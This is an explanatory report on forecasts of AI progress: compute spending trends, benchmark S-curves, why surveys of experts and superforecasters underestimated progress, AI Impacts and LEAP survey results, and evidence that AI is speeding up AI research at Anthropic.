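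Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's total only about threefold, so the leading companies have been taking a larger share. If the top two companies started with 20% and kept growing at those rates, they would have more than 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

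Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stall when this happens. Even with flat spending, companies would add new chips to the ones they already have, each generation of chips would be better than the last, and researchers could keep improving their methods.

Ord argues that the rapid growth of reinforcement learning could happen only once, because companies began by spending so little on it that a tenfold increase added almost nothing to the total cost of training. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the cost of pre-training increases the total by only 9%. Once the two costs are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord judged that xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that other companies were close behind. He expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before cheap growth ended.

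Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's estimate relies on a few data points from a company's charts, and that better training methods can greatly improve the returns on compute. In one study at much smaller scales, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a common older method.

The cost of long answers also falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to do the same. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

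The slowdown that Ord's argument implies has not yet appeared in scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5's release. That is about 15 points a year, slightly faster than the average since reasoning models appeared. But Ord had allowed for further gains from reinforcement learning, and the index doesn't measure how much more the newer models cost to train and run.

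## Why most forecasts were too slow

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders tended to expect progress too soon, and not by much. If they said something would happen within six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

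Revenue forecasts were consistently too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which overestimated the pace of progress on most other measures, gave its largest company revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

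But the gap between superforecasters and experts has changed over time. In 2022, superforecasters gave lower chances than experts on all four AI benchmarks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By 2025, the two groups gave nearly the same median chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2030, at 20.5% and 20.4%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than experts did.

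### The S-curve in benchmark scores

One error Todd admits to is underrating benchmark gains that start from a low score. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%, but it is easy to treat it like a rise from 10% to 12%.

The reason is the way scores depend on ability. When Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, it used this formula for the chance p that a model answers a question correctly:

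p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. Rearranging gives the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b). A 50% chance has log-odds of 0. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so its log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.4, and those of a 20% chance are about −1.4. If ability grows steadily, the log-odds rise in a straight line, but the percentage follows an S-curve. It barely moves near 0%, climbs quickly through the middle and levels off near 100%.

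FrontierMath seems to fit this well:

| Date | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 2% | −3.9 |
| End of 2025 | 40% | −0.4 |
| September 2026 | 94% | +2.8 |

The two steps are nearly equal, at 3.5 and 3.2, although the second took less time.

But progress within the first step was very uneven. OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to 24% within about a month of the benchmark's release. OpenAI measured that 24% itself, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts o3's best score in Epoch AI's own tests at 18.7%. Based on Epoch AI's test results for both o3 and the end of 2025, the log-odds rose by 2.4 in that month and by only 1.1 over the whole of 2025.

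A forecaster at the end of 2025 who expected another year like the last one would have predicted 67% for the end of 2026 by extending the log-odds, or 63% by extending the raw percentages. Both are far below 94%. The choice of scale matters very little except near 0% and 100%, where it matters a lot.

The S-curve also doesn't explain the largest miss in the 2021 contest. Those forecasters predicted 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% on MATH for successive years, starting from 6.9%. In log-odds, their forecasts rose by 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, which is close to a straight line, so they had already allowed for an S-curve. The actual rise in the first year was 2.6, so they underestimated the speed by a factor of almost four.

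### Splitting the difference between two trends

The speed of progress is hardest to judge just after it has changed. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to its earlier rate. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two rates, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

METR's time horizons show how much a forecast can miss by splitting the difference between a long-run trend and a recent, faster one. From a horizon of one hour in March 2025, the long-run trend implied about 7 hours by November 2026, and the pace of 2024 implied 19 hours. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 12 hours, less than half of the 27 hours that METR measured on its newer, harder tasks. On that scale, splitting the difference accounts for slightly more than half of the shortfall. The rest comes from growth speeding up again, and Todd also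 gave too little weight to that possibility.

Todd had corrected for this by the end of 2025, and later forecasts were more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to have an 80% time horizon of about three hours at the end of 2026, but it reached that in the spring. Todd forecast six hours, which looks on track.

When forecasters can't tell which of two trends will hold, a forecast between them is sensible and should be too high about as often as too low. In January 2026 Cotra raised her forecast for the end of the year only from a little under 20 hours to 24, because she couldn't tell whether the recent pace was really faster. By March she thought 24 hours was much too conservative and guessed over 100, although METR's November figure of 27 hours was closer to her January forecast. Forecasters can also give the newest result too much weight. In the AI Digest survey, people who answered before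 o3's release were about 30 points too low on FrontierMath, and those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high. The Epoch AI analyst who reviewed the survey had expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of 2025 and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. The result was 40.7%, and the analyst now thinks o3 influenced that view too much.

This explanation fits 2025 and 2026 best. Many questions from those years depended on whether the faster pace would last, so forecasters who hedged were too low on many of them at once. The explanation can't account for 2021, when there was no faster trend on MATH to weigh against the slow one.

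### Spending

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated how much companies would spend on training. For the most expensive training run by the end of 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch AI thought a run in 2023 could already cost $60 million. The superforecasters' longer-range forecasts implied that spending would grow by 6% to 11% a year, but the cost of training leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

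The teams had to write down the reasons for their forecasts. One noted that training costs seemed "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". Another thought money might no longer be easy to get, because Meta and Google were cutting costs. Several expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to lower the cost of training. Companies instead used those savings to train much larger models.

But spending can't explain the jump on MATH in June 2022. One team cited PaLM, the model Google had built Minerva on, as evidence that training costs were flat. Results from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also count against this explanation. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters there underestimated progress on benchmarks but *overestimated* growth in computing power. If they had underestimated benchmark progress because they expected too little computing power, they should have underestimated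 both.

Spending matters more for long-range forecasts. Hadshar put the tournament's figures into an Epoch AI model that estimates the arrival date of transformative AI, which the tournament defined as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs. The largest cause of the difference was that the superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly.

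Even with the superforecasters' own inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. They may have had good reasons to reject the model, but their low forecasts of spending clearly explain only part of their caution.

### A new training method

One tournament team argued that models with more than about 100 billion weights would run short of text to learn from, so it predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla. Text was limited, but the team could not have known how well reinforcement learning, which needs far less new human writing, would later work on language models.

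Reasoning models trained this way then improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of Epoch AI's four measures. A forecast that extended the 2023 trend would have been too low. In 2022, Minerva had beaten the forecast for the MATH benchmark by 38 points, and almost 17 of those points came from a simpler new technique, which was to generate many answers and choose the most common one.

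However, a forecaster could know about a method and still underestimate progress. In March 2025 Todd named four drivers of progress: pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software. Todd predicted that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. But about half of the six or seven figures Todd gave for the end of 2026 were too low.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecast more accurately from an earlier date. His 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted that text predictors would turn into chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents. It also estimated the compute in 2024's largest training run well, though its political and cultural predictions mostly failed. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, says people with strong records like Kokotajlo's took straight lines on logarithmic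 charts seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. People remember his scenario partly because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence that this approach works in general. It does show that somebody could foresee both the higher spending and the new methods.

### The step from known problems to new results

Some forecasters expected AI to do well on problems with known answers but struggle to discover anything new. Todd gave this as a reason for putting the chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

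The same assumption affected forecasts outside mathematics. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people at predicting social and political events, partly because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew that argument because AI was by then solving important open problems in mathematics. AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus forecasting contest that August.

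A focus on novelty also misled AI Digest's respondents when they doubted that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high". That rating applied if a model could help experts develop a new kind of threat or meaningfully help people with only basic training create a known one. Epoch AI reports that many respondents thought new threats would be too hard for AI, and they seem to have been right. But they also doubted that AI could give beginners much help, and GPT-5.2 proved them wrong.

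Discovery is harder for AI than solving known problems, as the forecasters expected. AI alone has solved about 10% of the open problems on Epoch AI's list, compared with 94% of FrontierMath. But the forecasters expected this difficulty to hold AI back for many years, and it did so for only months. That misjudgment explains much of the error on open problems, but none of the error on MATH or MMLU, where every question had a known answer.

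### Base rates of slow change

Superforecasters often start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, described his reasoning about the Millennium problems in an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute. The seven problems were about a century old on average, and people had solved one, which he called "not exactly rapid progress".

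Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland's forecast came to depend mostly on how much he trusted that remark. He settled on a 40% chance by 2030, twice the median forecast among experts and twice that among superforecasters.

He gave a 2% chance for 2027, more because of the rules than because he doubted AI. He read the question as requiring the Clay Mathematics Institute to accept the solution, which it does only after at least two years from publication. On that reading, a proof would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count in 2027, and the 2026 proofs can't count before autumn 2028. Some of the low forecasts for early dates may therefore be less mistaken than they look.

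Mayland was willing to forecast exponential growth when he had a data series to extend, which existed for driverless cars but not for open mathematical problems. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. His forecasts of 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030 are exactly what you get by doubling that share every year.

Other forecasters had a trend to work from but doubted it would continue. Researchers had measured a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of training image classifiers over seven years. Hadshar records that some tournament teams projected the trend forward, but another warned that such rates "usually revert to the mean".

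Expecting slow change works well in many fields. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the tournament's hydrogen and carbon-removal questions, where progress was slower than either group expected. The same caution made them less accurate than experts on AI. Of the six explanations, this one best accounts for why superforecasters did worst in 2022, but it doesn't explain why the experts' forecasts were also too low.

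### Whether the pattern comes from selection

A sceptic could object that people choose which forecasts to grade after seeing the results, and that surprising results get more attention. The choice of forecasts clearly affects the conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger grades the loudest public claims and finds that four of the five settled ones did not come true in time. Todd looked mainly at surveys about benchmarks and revenue, and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred.

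Questions fixed in advance avoid most of this problem. The 2022 tournament's questions were fixed in advance, and AI did better than forecasters expected on all four benchmarks. The AI Digest survey also fixed its questions in advance, but its results were more mixed. Respondents could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Epoch AI found that between 70% and 87% of these ranges did so on each of the five benchmarks, for an average of 81%, which is almost perfect calibration. For AI companies' revenue the figure was only 58%. (Between 111 and 149 people gave usable ranges for each question.)

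An older survey also had mixed results. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after ChatGPT's release, concluded that their predictions as a whole were "just right".

Between 2021 and 2025, forecasters outside the AI companies usually underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and on exams, as well as AI revenue, though AI did not beat every forecast.

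Sceptics also object that benchmarks measure whatever companies train their models to do. This is largely correct, since the acceleration Epoch AI found was mainly in mathematics and programming, which companies have targeted. But forecasters had to predict scores on those same benchmarks, and they could have allowed for targeted training. Some did, which is one reason the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Targeted training also can't explain why revenue beat the forecasts, since revenue depends on what customers will pay for.

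### Progress per dollar

Perhaps AI improved no faster per dollar than people expected, and companies simply spent more. A forecaster who assumed the largest training run would cost $35 million was predicting the results of a much smaller run than the one that took place.

This is hard to test because hardly anyone forecast what AI would achieve at a stated level of spending. But forecasters in the tournament did predict two things that determine what AI can achieve per dollar.

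Superforecasters underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy. Their median forecast for 2024 was 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that Epoch AI's estimate was already above their 90% range by 2023. The comparison exaggerates their error, because they were forecasting retail prices and large companies may pay only a third to a half as much.

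The other factor is how much each operation achieves. The superforecasters expected the efficiency of training image classifiers to improve by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year. Recent estimates for language models range from about 1.6 to 10. Image classifiers and language models are different, but both comparisons suggest that a dollar achieved more than the superforecasters expected. The jump on MATH in 2022 also came when training costs looked flat, so the objection is weak for the early misses.

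Unexpected spending may explain more of the forecasting errors of 2025 and 2026 than of the earlier ones. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the 2025 surveys did not record how much spending their forecasters assumed. The price of reaching any given score has been falling quickly, but the newest records may still have cost far more than forecasters had in mind. Even if they did, the forecasts were too low, because they were for the best score at any price.

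## What AI researchers and forecasters expect next

Forecasts for the 2040s can't be checked yet, but several groups have asked AI researchers and forecasters long-range questions more than once. The results show how much the answers change over time and depend on wording. The longest series is the AI Impacts survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

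### The AI Impacts surveys

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues sent a survey to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at five major AI conferences or in one leading journal. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they contacted around 20,000 people and 15% responded. With 2,778 participants, the survey was the largest of AI researchers up to then. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had covered only two of the conferences.

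The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and judge what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them. A second question, on "full automation of labour", had almost the same definition, but for occupations instead of tasks.

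Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. For all tasks, the averaged curve from the 2023 survey reached a 10% chance in 2027 and a 50% chance in 2047. The table lists the 50% dates.

| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
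|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do all tasks barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that period. The larger sample doesn't explain the change, because researchers from the newly added venues gave answers similar to those of the other researchers.

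Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Both surveys included the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. The expected date moved one year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of the tasks. Part of the difference arises because most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the 13-year shift seems to reflect a changed outlook on AI in general more than revised forecasts for many individual tasks.

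The fourth survey had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. They answered it in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Not every predicted date moved earlier; the date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics moved about four years later.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

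The 2023 respondents predicted that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people 69 years before they could do every occupation, and the gap was even wider in the earlier surveys. Because occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too, or be close to it. Different opinions among the respondents can't explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues gave the two questions to random parts of the same sample, with 1,714 people answering about tasks and 774 about occupations.

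Grace and colleagues do not know why the occupations question drew later dates than the tasks question, but they suggest several possibilities. The occupations group estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, before estimating a date for all jobs. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Only the tasks question told people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science, so some people in the occupations group may have allowed for a war or a ban. People may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or consider when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

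Respondents most often named computing and mathematics jobs as the last to be automated, with 91 answers, followed by jobs in the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. But AI has since beaten forecasts by more years in mathematics than in any other field.

A second framing effect appears within each question. Half the respondents estimated the years in which a milestone would reach given probabilities, and the other half estimated its probability by given years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. Answers about retail sales differed in the same way. Among respondents asked for the year in which machines would have an even chance of being able to do the job, about 85% answered 2043 or earlier. Among those asked how likely this was by 2043, only about half answered 50% or more. Nobody knows which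 version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight.

Shifts this large suggest that many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out from cues in the question. Any single date is therefore weak evidence of when the technology will arrive. Changes between surveys are somewhat better evidence, because the wording stayed nearly the same. The 2023 shift toward earlier dates holds even if only the framing that produces later dates is counted for that year. That framing gave 34 years, less than the 37 years that both framings combined gave in 2022.

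The answers are also hard to reconcile. In 2023 respondents expected machines to do every task better than people in 24 years, but to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics only in 27. They probably didn't compare the two questions, since each person saw only a few of the tasks. Both forecasts could just about be right, because mathematicians rarely solve such problems, so a machine could be better than them for years before it solved one.

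### How the pooling affects the date

The headline dates also depend on how analysts combine thousands of answers. Suppose five researchers give chances of 0%, 1%, 4%, 60% and 95% that something will happen by a certain year. Their average is 32% and their median is 4%. Real answers are also lopsided. The average estimate of the chance that machines could do all occupations within 50 years was about 25%, and the median was 10%.

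Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data by merging the two questions and taking the median instead of the average.

| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

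(The 50% date for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116.)

Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better method here, so the last row is not a correction of the first. Adamczewski chose the median mostly for convenience, because it gives the same result whether one pools probabilities or years. The case for merging the two questions is stronger. Far more people have quoted the tasks date than the occupations date, so the public has mostly heard the earlier of the two.

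Adamczewski also found a flaw in the curve-fitting. Each curve has two adjustable parameters but must match three answers, so some fit badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But replacing the curves with ones that pass through all three answers made little difference to the pooled dates.

Researchers disagree widely however their answers are pooled. On the merged question, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. Respondents seem only partly aware of how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

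### Who answers

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. This worry is reasonable, since 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not take part.

AI Impacts replies that 15% is normal or better for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but rates fall as mailing lists grow, and the expected rate for a list of more than 20,000 is about 10%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents received about $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

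AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't responded. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average invitee, but they made up only about a tenth of the total. People with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to take part, and they expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. If a third of invitees were in this group, they would make up 28% of respondents. Correcting for that five-point gap would make the forecast date only about half a year earlier (5% of 11 years).

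Critics have mostly worried that people who fear AI are more willing to answer the survey. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence against the worry for the risk estimates, but weaker evidence for the forecast dates. AI Impacts did not report the same comparison for dates, and researchers could skip a survey about the future because they think AI is overrated, even if they have no view on extinction.

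Whom a survey invites can affect its results much more than who replies. Nine in ten of AI Digest's respondents, who came largely from Twitter and personal networks, expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. The researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, who came from conference programmes, gave it less than a 50% chance by then.

### Whether researchers expect progress to speed up

Most researchers think that progress in their area of AI has already sped up. In a 2023 survey, 60% said it was faster in the second half of their time working in the area than in the first, and 17% said the opposite. The split was similar in 2022, and the gap was slightly wider in 2016. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years, so the comparison covers a short and unusually busy period.

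Grace and colleagues got a third estimate of when AI will reach human level by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, for example, the rest would take another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for all tasks and far below the 93 years for all occupations. This projection assumes a constant pace, so it would be shorter if it included the speed-up that most respondents had reported.

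The survey also asked about an argument for an "intelligence explosion". According to this argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up further research, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument an even chance of being broadly correct. In more specific forecasts, respondents were cautious about the first few years after high-level machine intelligence. They put the chance of dramatically faster technological progress at 20% within two years and 80% within 30 years. They put the chance of machines vastly better than people at every profession at 10% within two years and 60% within 30 years.

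The median researcher took the possibility of an explosion seriously but did not expect one straight away. These opinions have changed much less than the forecast dates. Between 2016 and 2023, only one of the medians changed, from 50% to 60%, while the forecast date for full automation of labour moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel consists of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Members forecast about once a month and explain their reasoning, and a sample of the public answers the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* analyses 1.7 million words of the members' explanations. It also attributes about half of the spread in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty, so a lot of doubt would remain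 even if they all agreed.

In the summer of 2025 the panel forecast how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at 8, the technology of a century, agriculture is at 9 and the rise of humans is at 10. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the panel answered again. Forecasting Research Institute figures for people who took part both times show these average ratings:

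| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters, whose 2022 forecasts of AI progress were too slow, closed about half of the gap with the experts in nine months. Individual ratings moved in both directions, however, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by as much. The clearest change was in which outcome participants thought most likely. The share of experts whose first choice was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and superforecasters' most common choice moved from technology of the decade to technology of the century.

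In spring 2026 panellists also forecast whether and when more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The panel defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work.

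The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Reports of these results can easily turn 2050 into the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, which is too early. Half of 80% is only 40%. To reach 50% overall, the conditional chance has to be 62.5%, which lies halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, or around 2057. (This is approximate, since it combines the medians of separate answers.)

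This result seems inconsistent with the AI Impacts surveys. LEAP's version of AGI needs no physical skills and may cost more than a human worker, so it should arrive before high-level machine intelligence. Yet LEAP's experts in 2026 gave a date about ten years later than the one the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave for the harder milestone. The rule about agreement probably explains some of the gap, because a panel could argue for years about whether a system qualifies. The two samples also differ, and AI Impacts' date for the automation of all occupations is 2116, so LEAP's date could count as early or late depending on which AI Impacts question it is compared with.

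The panel gave these answers four months before the Navier–Stokes proof and six months before METR's 27-hour result and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some panellists would presumably give earlier dates now, although the ratings of AI's importance suggest most people revise their views slowly. Between the two rounds, AI did far better on FrontierMath than the experts had predicted, but 74% of participants changed their ratings by no more than a point.

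### Expectations about the consequences

Experts tend to expect good results from AI overall. In the spring round, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Nearly three-quarters of the experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

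They also think the risks depend heavily on how fast AI advances. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compares forecasts for slow AI progress with forecasts for rapid progress at both mental and physical work. The experts' estimates imply that the risk of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of the world's population is five times as high if progress is rapid. In that scenario, they attribute to AI about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe that deadly from any cause this century. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a very large one happened.

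Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents were divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The two surveys are too different to show that opinion has shifted. The support for a slowdown in the new survey suggests that those researchers don't expect progress to stall by itself, though a preference isn't a forecast.

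### How much weight the long-range dates deserve

Forecasters' past accuracy has not been much help in choosing between their long-range predictions about AI. In the AI Digest survey, respondents' accuracy on the 2025 benchmarks was almost unrelated to the dates they gave for high-level machine intelligence. Experts beat superforecasters on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, but four years later the two groups' median dates on LEAP's AGI question were only three years apart.

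One reason may be that next year's benchmark score depends mainly on whether a trend continues, while the date when machines can do every task depends on whether progress in mathematics and programming carries over to jobs such as wiring a house, which the 2023 respondents put 17 years away. People who agree about the trend can still disagree about whether that progress will carry over.

The researchers' long-range forecast for famous open problems in mathematics has already proved more than two decades too late. This failure can't show that long-range dates are too late in general, because by 2026 a forecast of 2050 can only be settled if the event happens early. If other milestones arrive decades later than forecast, nobody will know for a long time.

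AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. Grace argues that they are worth collecting because policy already rests on guesses about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is advising a government.

For a government deciding whether to prepare for such machines in the 2030s, the earlier part of each forecast is more useful than its median. The 2023 curve for all tasks passes 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, which implies roughly 35% by 2039. LEAP's experts gave about 20% for AGI by 2039, once the chance that it never comes this century is included. Adamczewski's merged curve is lower and doesn't reach 20% until 2048. Depending on the survey and the method, the chance by 2039 ranges from about one in three to well under one in five.

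## Whether AI is now speeding up its own development

The researchers and panellists gave those dates before November 2026, when METR published evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development at one leading company. Progress had also sped up after companies began training reasoning models in 2024, but people had invented that method. Now AI may be doing enough of the research to make each new model arrive sooner. If so, and if the effect keeps growing, forecasts that assume a steady pace give dates that are too late.

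### The feedback argument

AI does some of the work of AI research. That research produces better AI, which then does more of the work or does it better. Progress could therefore keep speeding up even if companies hired nobody and bought no extra chips.

Experts disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views. Some observers think fully automated research is on the way and could rapidly accelerate progress. Others see the use of AI in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

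How much AI speeds up its own development depends heavily on how important researchers' work is compared with computing power, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple rule that weights the two equally. Under this rule, the speed at which a company finds better methods is proportional to the square root of the product of its research work and its computing power for experiments. Doubling both doubles the speed, but doubling only one multiplies it by about 1.41.

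Suppose AI makes a company's researchers 1.7 times as productive, while its supply of chips grows no faster than before. Its methods then improve √1.7, or about 1.3, times as fast. But progress also comes from training models on more chips each year. If better methods and more chips each contribute half, overall progress is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.3, or 1.15, times as fast.

By the same rule, AI could make overall progress 1.7 times as fast only if methods improved 2.4 times as fast, which would require researchers to be about six times as productive (2.4²). Doubling the overall pace would require them to be nine times as productive.

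The other important factor is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Imagine AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the first doubling of its efficiency takes a year. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, but suppose each further doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before.

| Doubling of efficiency | If only researchers' work matters | If work and chips matter equally |
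|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 12.7 months |
| Third | 6.8 months | 13.5 months |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 14.3 months |

In the middle column, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so in theory an unlimited number would fit into four years. In the last column, progress slows down, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate as in the middle column. Real cases are less tidy. For example, better methods can reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which would loosen the limit set by chips. But the table shows why people who agree that AI is helping with research can still disagree completely about where this leads.

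### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

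METR's main published measurement comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose at a fairly well-measured rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

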